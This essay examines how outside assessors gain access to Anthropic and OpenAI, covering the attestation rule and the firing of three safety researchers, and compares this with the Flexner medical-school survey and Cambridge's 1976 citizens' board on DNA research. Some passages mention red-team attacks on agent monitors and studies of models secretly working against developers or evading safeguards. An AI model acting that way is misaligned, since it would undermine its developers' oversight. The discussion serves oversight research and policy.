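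Anthropic allows and encourages its staff to share information with the METR team much as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's six researchers have an employee's access and therefore an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Bank examiners also differ in that the bank cannot choose or remove them.

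METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests that even a very small team can find flaws. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood, also found new weaknesses. METR published the results in October. Both exercises passed the first test of an effective overseer by finding flaws that the companies' own staff had missed. Their narrow targets made the small size of the teams less of a problem.

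### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the terms on his blog, thezvi, and other details come from Mother Jones and NPR. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and a dash marks a term missing from all these accounts.

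| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question studied** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | How models misbehaved in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | What a model's internal workings reveal about unwanted behaviour during training |
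| **Duration** | Four months, with a team of six | — | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | — |
| **Systems seen** | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data; test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records, all from that one run | Selected models, some unreleased; alignment tests and results; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
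| **Staff interviews** | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — |
| **Publication and redaction** | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some lessons |
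| **Cooling-off period** | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The projects are worthwhile. Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether the models do so under pressure in tests, whether they have tried to do so in use inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled the study's scope.

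The dispute is about whether these projects fulfil Altman's promise. In October METR had proposed that assessors should ideally have access comparable to an employee's to code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than this proposal. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves the individual members of some assessors' teams.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, had complained about the lack of access to staff and internal messages. She told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who does not know a team exists will not ask for its records, but an engineer may mention the team in passing. Staff messages could also show who knew about a problem and when, which remains an open question for the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

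Mowshowitz welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he concluded that the access fell far short of an employee's. He also objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In September, OpenAI had listed a similar check among its priorities for assessors, which was to ask whether staff had kept to the conditions of a safety case.

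OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns. OpenAI is right about the standards, and it may be sensible for a first attempt to start small. But Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, so OpenAI had an example to follow.

Companies have a reason to limit access, because each outside organisation that holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good argument for keeping the models' architecture off limits, as Anthropic does, but a weaker one for choosing which engineers an assessor may talk to, because an assessor can hear a safety concern without taking any files.

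### Attestation

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls *attestation*, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was off for a week during a training run. The researcher can look for a gap in the system's logs and, if there is one, publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation. If the logs are outside the agreed access, the researcher has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, the public will learn that Apollo could not confirm some relevant information, but not that the monitor was off.

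The rule has a fair purpose, because engineers misremember things and repeat rumours, and a serious accusation should rest on more than one person's remark. Journalists look for a second source for the same reason, but they do not usually need that source to be the accused company. The rule is also harsher when combined with the other limits, because internal messages would often provide the independent proof, and Apollo cannot read them.

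Attestation could still be useful if OpenAI answered quickly and seldom refused. A formal statement is harder to disown than a casual remark, and a false one could embarrass the company or expose it to legal action. Apollo's reports would be much more informative if they included how many confirmations Apollo requested and how many OpenAI refused.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Staff must also feel safe talking to assessors. In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

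Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

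On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee. They feared that their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

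OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives in full. They said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of policy and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company forgives mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. They promised that contracts with outside assessors would follow within weeks.

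The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee can raise genuine safety concerns and also break a reasonable rule about confidential files, and a company can use a real breach as an excuse to remove a critic. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower than METR had sought.

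Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make assessors less effective. Employees know that three colleagues, including one whose job was to deal with METR, were dismissed over the handling of information, but they do not know what those colleagues did wrong. The safest course for an engineer is therefore to tell assessors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a list of what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it, which would not require revealing anything about the three. The Safety and Security Committee could also review the internal investigation and, because it is a body of directors, would not have to make the file public.

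All three have since criticised the terms OpenAI gave its assessors, which they think make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. According to Mowshowitz, Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### Who pays the assessors and who chooses them

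According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, though developers give it access and computing credits. It can afford this because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. The credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of that, so METR could probably have paid for them itself. Donors or governments can replace a developer's money, but only the developer can provide access such as the transcripts or a version of Sol without the hacking safeguards.

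Goodfire, a company, is in a more delicate position. OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, The Information reported, but Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that its owners value their independence. Even so, Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since the main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to helping the safety function than to overseeing it.

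According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be competent and independent, and they may not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. That rule doesn't cover future ties, so an assessor who hopes to work at the developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now. A cooling-off period would help, but it would make the job less attractive to the few people qualified for it, whose skills are in demand at every AI company.

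The field is small, and its members often have ties to one another. METR, which is assessing both OpenAI and Anthropic, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so he may have to weigh reports from an organisation that grew out of his own. Working at both companies lets METR notice when one lacks a safeguard that the other has, although confidentiality may prevent it from saying so. Any blind spot in METR's methods would also affect the oversight of both.

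Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and experts told Reuters that this puts the assessors' independence in doubt. A company can decline to renew an agreement after a critical report, without giving a reason. METR has written that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, so losing an agreement could seriously harm that work.

METR's record at Anthropic is more reassuring. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2025) saw the unredacted drafts and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. The next year it was much more critical. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models to assess the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that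 AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR published this criticism in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other assessor.

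## Abraham Flexner and the reform of American medical schools

AI companies chose the assessors they admitted in 2026 for their technical skill. In 1908, by contrast, the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, an educational charity, hired Abraham Flexner, a former schoolteacher with no medical training, to inspect every medical school in the United States and Canada. He published his findings in 1910, and by 1929 more than 40% of the American schools no longer existed. Flexner is probably the best-known layman to have reformed a profession, although doctors had begun the reform before he arrived and did much of the enforcement.

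In 1905 Flexner gave up the school he ran to study psychology, philosophy and science at Harvard, according to the magazine MD (1978). He also learned some brain anatomy from his brother Simon at the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. After a period at German universities, he wrote a book attacking American colleges, which impressed Henry Pritchett, the president of the Carnegie Foundation. According to Hektoen International (2020), Pritchett wanted an outsider for the medical survey because he thought doctors could not or would not criticise their colleagues.

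### The doctors behind the survey

The American Medical Association, the main body representing doctors, had created a Council on Medical Education in 1904, and the council had already inspected the schools. *The Chicago Conference on Medical Education* (1907), a medical journal's account of the council's annual meeting, reports that of 160 American schools, 81 scored above the pass mark of 70%, 47 scored between 50% and 70%, and 32 scored below 50%. The inspectors counted how many of each school's graduates failed the state licensing examinations, but found that a good result could be misleading, because a student could cram for a written paper in a short course and still know nothing of laboratory or hospital work.

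The council announced these totals but did not publish its full results because it feared losing the support of the doctors it represented, according to the AAO-HNS Bulletin (2014), a magazine for ear, nose and throat surgeons. It turned to the Carnegie Foundation instead. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* describes this request as a way to promote the council's own plans for reform. Flexner's biographer Thomas Neville Bonner, quoted on the student history site *The Man, The Moment*, wrote that the council's findings guided the survey but that the council stayed out of sight so that nobody could call the survey biased.

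Pritchett partly disclosed the council's role in his introduction to Flexner's report, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (Flexner, 1910). He wrote that the foundation had checked every detail about the schools against the association's inspection data, and he thanked the council's chairman, Arthur Bevan, and its secretary, Nathan Colwell. A careful reader could tell from this that the profession's leaders had helped with the survey, but not that they had asked for it.

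Flexner was an outsider in that he had no job in medicine and no medical school to protect, but his ideas were much less independent. He had been an undergraduate at Johns Hopkins University, and he judged every other medical school against the one there. His advisers included his brother and William Welch, who had organised that school. Flexner later called himself an "intelligent thief" who had taken all his ideas from others (Hektoen International, 2017).

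### What a layman could check

Johns Hopkins opened its medical school in 1893. It admitted only students with a bachelor's degree, had an endowment and its own hospital, and employed laboratory teachers who gave all their time to teaching and research. Most of its competitors had started as businesses. Local doctors rented a hall, lectured and split the fees, so they had little reason to turn away anyone who could pay. Flexner considered Johns Hopkins the standard for a good medical school, and he assessed how far each of the others fell short of it.

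Flexner visited all 155 schools within about a year and a half. At each one, he checked the entrance requirements and whether the school followed them, the size and training of the teaching staff, income from fees and endowment, the laboratories, and students' access to hospital patients. He sent his findings to the schools for correction, according to *Flexner's Process*, another page of the student history site.

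Flexner could make these checks without diagnosing a patient. He compared schools' printed claims with their rooms and files, and often found large differences. Halifax Medical College advertised first-class laboratories for three subjects, but he found a single wretched room used for all three. The University of Buffalo's medical department promised unusually thorough training in taking patients' histories, but its clinic kept no adequate records. The accounts showed that nearly half of the schools had incomes below $10,000 a year, too little to pay for proper laboratories.

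Flexner also tested the schools' main defence, that the country needed more doctors. The dean of Minnesota's medical school gave him a list of places that had asked for a doctor. Fifty-nine were towns in Minnesota, and Flexner found that they already had 149 doctors between them. Across the United States there was one doctor for every 568 people, compared with one for every 2,000 in Germany.

Flexner's visits were short. He saw the University of Kansas' two medical sites, in different towns, on the same day, 8 November 1909. He dismissed them as "two half-schools", according to the university's *Educational and Institutional Reform*. Schools complained that such brief inspections were unfair. Pritchett replied that a trained observer could quickly grasp the spirit and facilities of a school, and that every further inquiry had confirmed Flexner's conclusions. Pritchett had commissioned the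 work, so his assurance is not independent, but a short visit is enough to establish some basic failings, such as the lack of a laboratory.

Flexner had no legal right to enter medical schools, and a few questioned whether any outside body should publish facts about them, but most cooperated. The Carnegie Foundation used its endowment to support college teachers, and in 1909 it announced that it would exclude any college that had an unfit medical school. A university that refused to let Flexner in therefore risked exclusion from this funding as well as bad publicity.

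### Schools and graduates before and after 1910

Schmick (2022), in *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*, writes that Flexner recommended closing all but 28 schools in the United States. The historian E. Richard Brown counted the schools that existed in several years, and the student site's *Public Reaction* quotes his figures:

| Year | Medical schools |
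|---|---|
| 1904 | 166 |
| 1910 | 133 |
| 1915 | 104 |
| 1929 | 76 |

Other counts differ by a few schools, partly because some include Canada or schools of osteopathy. In Brown's figures, the United States lost 33 schools in the six years before Flexner published and 29 in the five years after, or between five and six a year in both periods. These totals give little sign that his report sped up the closures, although without it the decline might have slowed once the weakest schools had gone.

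The number of graduates also fell, from 4,641 in 1908 by Flexner's count to about 3,500 in 1915 by the American Medical Association's. Flexner had wanted a much larger cut, to about 2,000 a year. He allowed one new doctor for every 1,500 people added to the population and one replacement for every two doctors who died. The replacement rate was based on the assumption that the country already had far too many doctors, and it did not account for which patients the remaining doctors would be willing to treat.

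### How much was Flexner's doing

Schools had begun to close before Flexner published, including a dozen in the year before he wrote. He gave the cost of laboratories as a reason. Lectures were cheap, but modern medicine required laboratories, and a school that paid for them could no longer make a profit from fees. By 1907, about 50 schools had also agreed to require a year of university science before admission.

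*The Impact of the Flexner Report on the Fate of Medical Schools* (Hiatt and Stockton, 2004) comes closest to a direct count of the closures due to Flexner. It attributes the closure or merger of 12 of 168 schools (7%) to his report, and suggests that the true number may be 38 (22%). The report's influence on another 33 schools was unclear, and 97 did not close or merge because of it. However, Hiatt and Stockton based these figures on a web search for comments about the report's effects, in which they read 378 sites. A small school that closed in 1911 may have been missed because nobody wrote about it. They also did not compare Flexner's verdicts with the schools' fates, so their figures can't show how well he predicted which would survive.

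The totals allow only a rough comparison. If 76 schools were open in 1929, at least 48 more survived than Flexner wanted, unless new ones had opened. Some had met his objections, as Kansas did by reforming. The 1929 total was much closer to the 81 schools that had passed the council's inspection in 1907, though these were not necessarily the same schools. A bad rating from the council or Flexner seems to have made a school more likely to fail, and state rules also mattered.

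The council had known since 1907 that half of the schools were inadequate but had not dared to publish the list. Flexner's own contribution was to name the schools and describe each one in print, and the press repeated his harshest descriptions. According to Barry's *The Great Influenza*, the foundation printed 15,000 copies of the report, newspapers investigated their local schools, and Flexner received at least one death threat.

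Publicity had limits, though. Andrews (2022), in *Reporting versus Reputation*, studied whether an authority's condemnation of medical schools could persuade patients to leave doctors trained there. He concluded that doctors' established reputations were a major obstacle. Patients who had trusted a doctor for years were unlikely to leave because of a bulletin about the doctor's old college.

The stronger pressure came from licensing and money. After the report, the council graded schools A, B or C, and automatically gave a C to any school owned by its own teachers. The Federation of State Medical Boards, formed in 1912, treated the association's grades as authoritative, according to the University of Houston's *The Flexner Report*. State boards decided who could practise, so a school with a poor grade had much less to offer students.

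The Carnegie Foundation refused to pay for the reforms. The money came from the General Education Board, a charity funded by John D. Rockefeller. Rockefeller's adviser Frederick Gates wanted medical schools to become centres of research. The historian Soma Hewa, quoted in the student site's *Immediate Reform*, describes the board's endowments as a "carrot and stick" for schools that applied to it. Without Rockefeller's money, Flexner's standard would have closed schools more easily than it improved them.

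The association's members also stood to gain financially from having fewer competitors, and the University of Houston lists reducing competition among the association's aims. Pritchett openly argued for limiting the number of doctors, saying that too many in a small town lowered everyone's standards. A layman was useful to the association's doctors because he could make that case without seeming to protect his own income.

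### Benefits and costs

The closures probably saved lives. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties between 1900 and 1930 by their distance from schools that closed and the number of graduates those schools had produced. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%, but infant mortality fell by 8% and mortality among everyone else by 4%. The most likely explanation is that many of the doctors lost to the closures would have done more harm than good.

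The size of the benefit is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (2023), estimates that closures within 200 miles reduced infant mortality by 4.2%. Both versions cover closures from before and after Flexner's report, so they are better evidence for closing bad schools than for Flexner's influence. An average across counties can also hide harm to people who lost the only doctors willing to treat them.

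Black Americans were the most likely to be in that position. Seven medical schools trained Black doctors in 1910, and Flexner thought only Howard and Meharry were worth keeping. The other five had closed by 1923. Flexner argued for training Black doctors partly to protect white people from infection, in a passage quoted in Washington University School of Medicine's *1910*.

Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated how many doctors the five closed schools might have trained by 2019. They started from each school's average number of graduates and assumed that it would have grown to a maximum of 100 a year. If the five schools had grown as fast as Howard and Meharry, they would have produced 27,773 more graduates. At the faster pace of Morehouse, a Black medical school that opened much later, the total would have been 35,315.

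These are large totals for small schools. The five together had averaged about 30 graduates a year, but in the model they produce 500 a year by 2019. The totals also include graduates of every race. About 71% of the 2019 graduates of Howard, Meharry and Morehouse were Black, so the number of Black doctors lost would be somewhat lower. When Campbell and colleagues included only the two schools still operating in 1912, they estimated a loss of between 10,587 and 13,403 graduates. Even that would be a serious loss for communities that had few doctors.

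Sources disagree about how far Flexner caused the closure of these Black medical schools. *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine*, an article about a new Black medical school, calls him the most influential factor. Campbell and colleagues call his report a turning point, but also cite the schools' lack of money, their students' poverty and segregation in earlier schooling. Enrolment had begun to fall by 1906, when medical schools started to require a high school diploma that many Black students had no chance to earn. Seven other Black medical schools had closed or merged before Flexner published his report.

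Knoxville's school closed in 1910 and New Orleans' in 1911, so both were probably failing already. Flexner is still open to criticism, because he could have recommended money for the weaker schools as well as closure. He and Pritchett made allowances elsewhere, proposing that southern schools could for now admit students straight from high school while eastern schools required two years of college. But Flexner held the Black schools to a standard that almost none of them could afford to meet, and the national surplus of doctors he described did not help patients whom white doctors would not see.

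Practitioners also objected to Flexner's proposal that professors work full-time at the medical school instead of treating private patients as well. In 1911 William Osler, one of the most admired doctors of his day, protested that such teachers would be "out of touch with the conditions" in which their students would work. *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*, an article sympathetic to homeopathy, quotes his letter. Osler had taught at Johns Hopkins, so even the experts who had built Flexner's model disagreed about parts of it. A century later Duffy (2011), in *The Flexner Report*, credited the scientific model with enormous advances but thought it had neglected the art of caring for patients.

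### Borrowing a standard

Flexner took his standard from the best doctors and applied it to the worst schools, whose owners had no say in the standard. He therefore did not have to rely on the schools to interpret his findings. He also chose evidence that anyone could see. A lay inspector could check some things at an AI developer in the same way, such as whether monitors were running during every hacking test.

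The inspector would still need allies like Flexner's. Flexner could publish what the council would not, but he depended on the council for data, on the state boards for their control of licences and on Rockefeller for money. His case is therefore weak evidence of how a lay reformer would fare against the leaders of a profession, or with only a report to publish. It also suggests that a lay reformer will overlook what the experts who help him overlook, as the Baltimore doctors were indifferent to who could afford their standard.

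Barry notes that progressives tried to standardise the training of lawyers in the same years and failed. He thinks they failed because anyone could read a statute, whereas only a trained specialist could isolate a germ. Medical reformers had more to build on, because medicine had recently gained methods that plainly worked and it was clear whether a school taught them.

AI safety has no equivalent of Johns Hopkins, the school Flexner used as his standard. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, and no developer has a method that the others accept as proof. A layman who inspected AI companies as Flexner inspected medical schools could make the careless ones copy the most careful one, but he could not know whether that company was safe and might spread its mistakes to the rest.

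## The citizens' board on genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to judge whether genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT threatened the city. Nobody had yet observed the danger, and biologists disagreed about it, whereas Flexner could judge medical schools by things that any visitor could see. The board spent the autumn hearing both sides, and its advice became law in February 1977.

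### The dispute over Harvard's laboratory

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, for instance by inserting an animal gene into a bacterium. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines that ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 (the least restrictive) to P4. They also called for biological containment, which meant using organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, such as the weakened *E. coli* rated EK2.

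Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, but several of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. A local newspaper reported the dispute, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, called two public hearings. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council also voted to create the review board, and it later extended the moratorium twice.

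The board could only advise the city council, which had real power over the universities. In *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the MIT historian Scheffler argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a matter of local public health. Massachusetts cities had broad powers to remove threats to health, so Cambridge could have banned the technique. Harvard and MIT therefore had good reason to answer the board's questions, whereas Google never had such a reason to answer its advisory council.

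### The members

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. The City of Cambridge (1976) recorded his reasons in a letter to the council. He rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and he doubted that he could find any who knew the subject and had not already taken a side. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the rest. Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, listed the people he chose instead:

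| Member | Occupation or public role |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale (first chair) | Doctor; the city's commissioner of health and hospitals |
| Daniel Hayes (vice-chair, later chair) | Businessman and former mayor |
| John Brusch | Doctor specialising in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Nun; secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
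| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University |
| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee and director of a family services charity |

Hayes was chairing the board by January, and later accounts give it eight or even seven members. Sullivan called them all laymen, which was only partly true. None did biological research, but Brusch knew how infections spread, and an engineer could read laboratory plans. The members were not all neutral, either. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, which had been campaigning on the issue before the board existed.

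### Learning from opponents

At the first council hearing, Vellucci asked Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearings, records the exchange. The board's members needed a much better understanding of the science. They met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. The testimony averaged about two hours per witness, far more than a legislative committee usually allows.

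Sullivan asked the board a narrow question, whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. The board could ask for reports from the universities' biohazard committees and for the plans of new laboratories, and it could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval. Sullivan also asked the universities to let the health commissioner attend their committees' meetings and read the minutes. The head of Harvard's committee said the commissioner was welcome.

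Members also went to see the work, and the MIT biologist Phillip Sharp met them and explained what the researchers planned to do. "I think we built a relationship," he recalls in *From Controversy to Cure*, an article about the period. Such a relationship can lead to capture, and Sharp later helped to found Biogen, one of the first companies to profit from the technique. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the research, still argues in GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the scientists who testified for it had too much to gain.

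The board ran itself like a court to guard against one-sided teaching. It heard and cross-examined scientists on both sides, as Leber (2025) recounts in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a sceptical history of the affair. Its members acted as a jury, and the researchers had to show that their work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

This format helps lay members because they do not have to think of every question themselves. Suppose a biologist assures the board that a weakened bacterium cannot live in the human gut. A former mayor may not know what to ask, but an opposing biologist can ask which strain the researchers tested and for how long. The former mayor then only has to judge whether the answer is good. A lay board with a single technical adviser has no such check on what the adviser tells it.

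Adversarial hearings can also favour the better advocates. Cambridge Day reports that the supporters had the more polished argument, but that the existing data favoured them too. Both sides can also overlook the same risk. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was then a young researcher in the field, told the Crimson that almost all of the debate was about accidental release and none of it about deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

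The method also needs qualified people who are free to disagree in public. Wald could oppose his own university's project and keep his professorship. Most people who know an unreleased AI model well work for its developer, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 suggests that witnesses willing to argue against the developer would be much harder to find.

### What the board added to the national rules

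The board reported to the city's health commissioner in December 1976 and to the council on 5 January 1977. It unanimously found that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines if the universities took further precautions. On 7 February the council defeated Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's recommendations 9–0. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

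The table compares the national guidelines with the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which put the board's proposals into law.

| Subject | NIH guidelines | Cambridge's additions |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee at each institution** | Required | Must include several disciplines, a laboratory technician and a community member with no tie to the institution |
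| **Training** | Not required in this form | Compulsory safety training for all laboratory staff, and a manual that the city reviews |
| **Organisms used in P3 laboratories** | EK2 strains not required for every experiment | EK2 strains or safer for every experiment |
| **Testing of organisms** | Not required in this form | Checks that the host strain is pure, and tests of whether common antibiotics still kill the altered organisms |
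| **Workers' health** | Not required in this form | Attempts to detect escaped organisms in workers, including in their gut bacteria; unusual illnesses investigated and reported to the city |
| **Most hazardous work** | Allowed in P4 laboratories | Banned if it needs more than P3 and EK2 containment |
| **Outside oversight** | Through federal funding | A Cambridge Biohazards Committee that reviews every proposal, visits laboratories and sets up a way for staff to report violations |
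| **Penalties** | Loss of federal funding | Fines of $200 a day and possible closure, whoever pays for the research |

Most of the additions concern who checks the work and who might get hurt doing it. In the spring of 1976, Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others at MIT. The group drew attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat and the absence of occupational health services. A nurse or a social worker can understand these problems without expertise in genetic engineering.

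The rule about EK2 strains was more technical, and the board took it from a University of Michigan study. Hayes explained that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories, and that a weaker strain would add a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the precautions would have been enough even for P4 experiments. He doubted that any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites had such a rule, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

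The rule soon caused trouble for researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that Cambridge forbade experiments he wanted to do, even though the NIH allowed them. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, admitted that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but he thought the rule gave scientists a reason to create suitably safe organisms if none yet existed.

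The board left the main scientific judgements to the NIH, which still decided how dangerous each type of experiment was and what each level of containment required, though the local committee had to approve experiments that the NIH later moved to a lower level. The board also declined to consider the philosophical questions raised by genetic engineering. But it insisted that decisions about risks and benefits should not stay within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It reported that, because its membership was broad, the fear that universities would lose money and staff under a ban played no part in its deliberations.

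### The alternative at Asilomar

The board started from rules written mainly by scientists. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause in some recombinant DNA experiments, because they did not know whether the results could be dangerous. In February 1975, a group of 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Most were molecular biologists or researchers in neighbouring fields. By Leber's count there were also 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. After three days, the participants agreed to lift the pause and draw up safety guidelines. An NIH committee made up mainly of biomedical researchers then wrote the detailed rules.

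Researchers at Asilomar had a strong case for regulating themselves. They had raised the alarm before anybody was hurt and stopped work without being ordered to. They also knew how to match the precautions to the experiment, which a city council could not have done. The Cambridge board depended on this work, since without the P and EK containment levels it would have had to allow or forbid the research as a whole. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote in 2008 that the meeting had changed the world, according to *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some academics defended self-regulation on principle. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, a 1977 article, describes a common belief among university teachers that outsiders should not restrict a field's inquiries, and warns that citizen involvement could set a precedent.

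The case for Cambridge's approach is that the people at Asilomar were deciding how much risk other people should bear. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where he lived, the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position. In a 1974 talk at MIT, Baltimore had said that scientists were "stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest".

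Specialists were better at ranking the experiments, and residents were better placed to say what a laboratory in a crowded city owed its neighbours. Cambridge got both kinds of judgment because its board started from the NIH's rules, which scientists had already written. AI developers have no common set of rules like these for a lay board to amend.

### The ordinance since 1977

The new Biohazards Committee began by asking three former members of the review board how to monitor the research. They advised it in December 1977, as Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*. By the spring of 1979 the committee had lost so many members that its chair warned there would soon be no proper committee to enforce the rules. The council had already accidentally repealed those rules in 1978.

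The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in Cambridge. The NIH could not use its grants to control a private company, and the 1977 ordinance was not written for industrial-scale fermentation. The council therefore revived the original review board to study commercial manufacture, according to McKibben's *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980).

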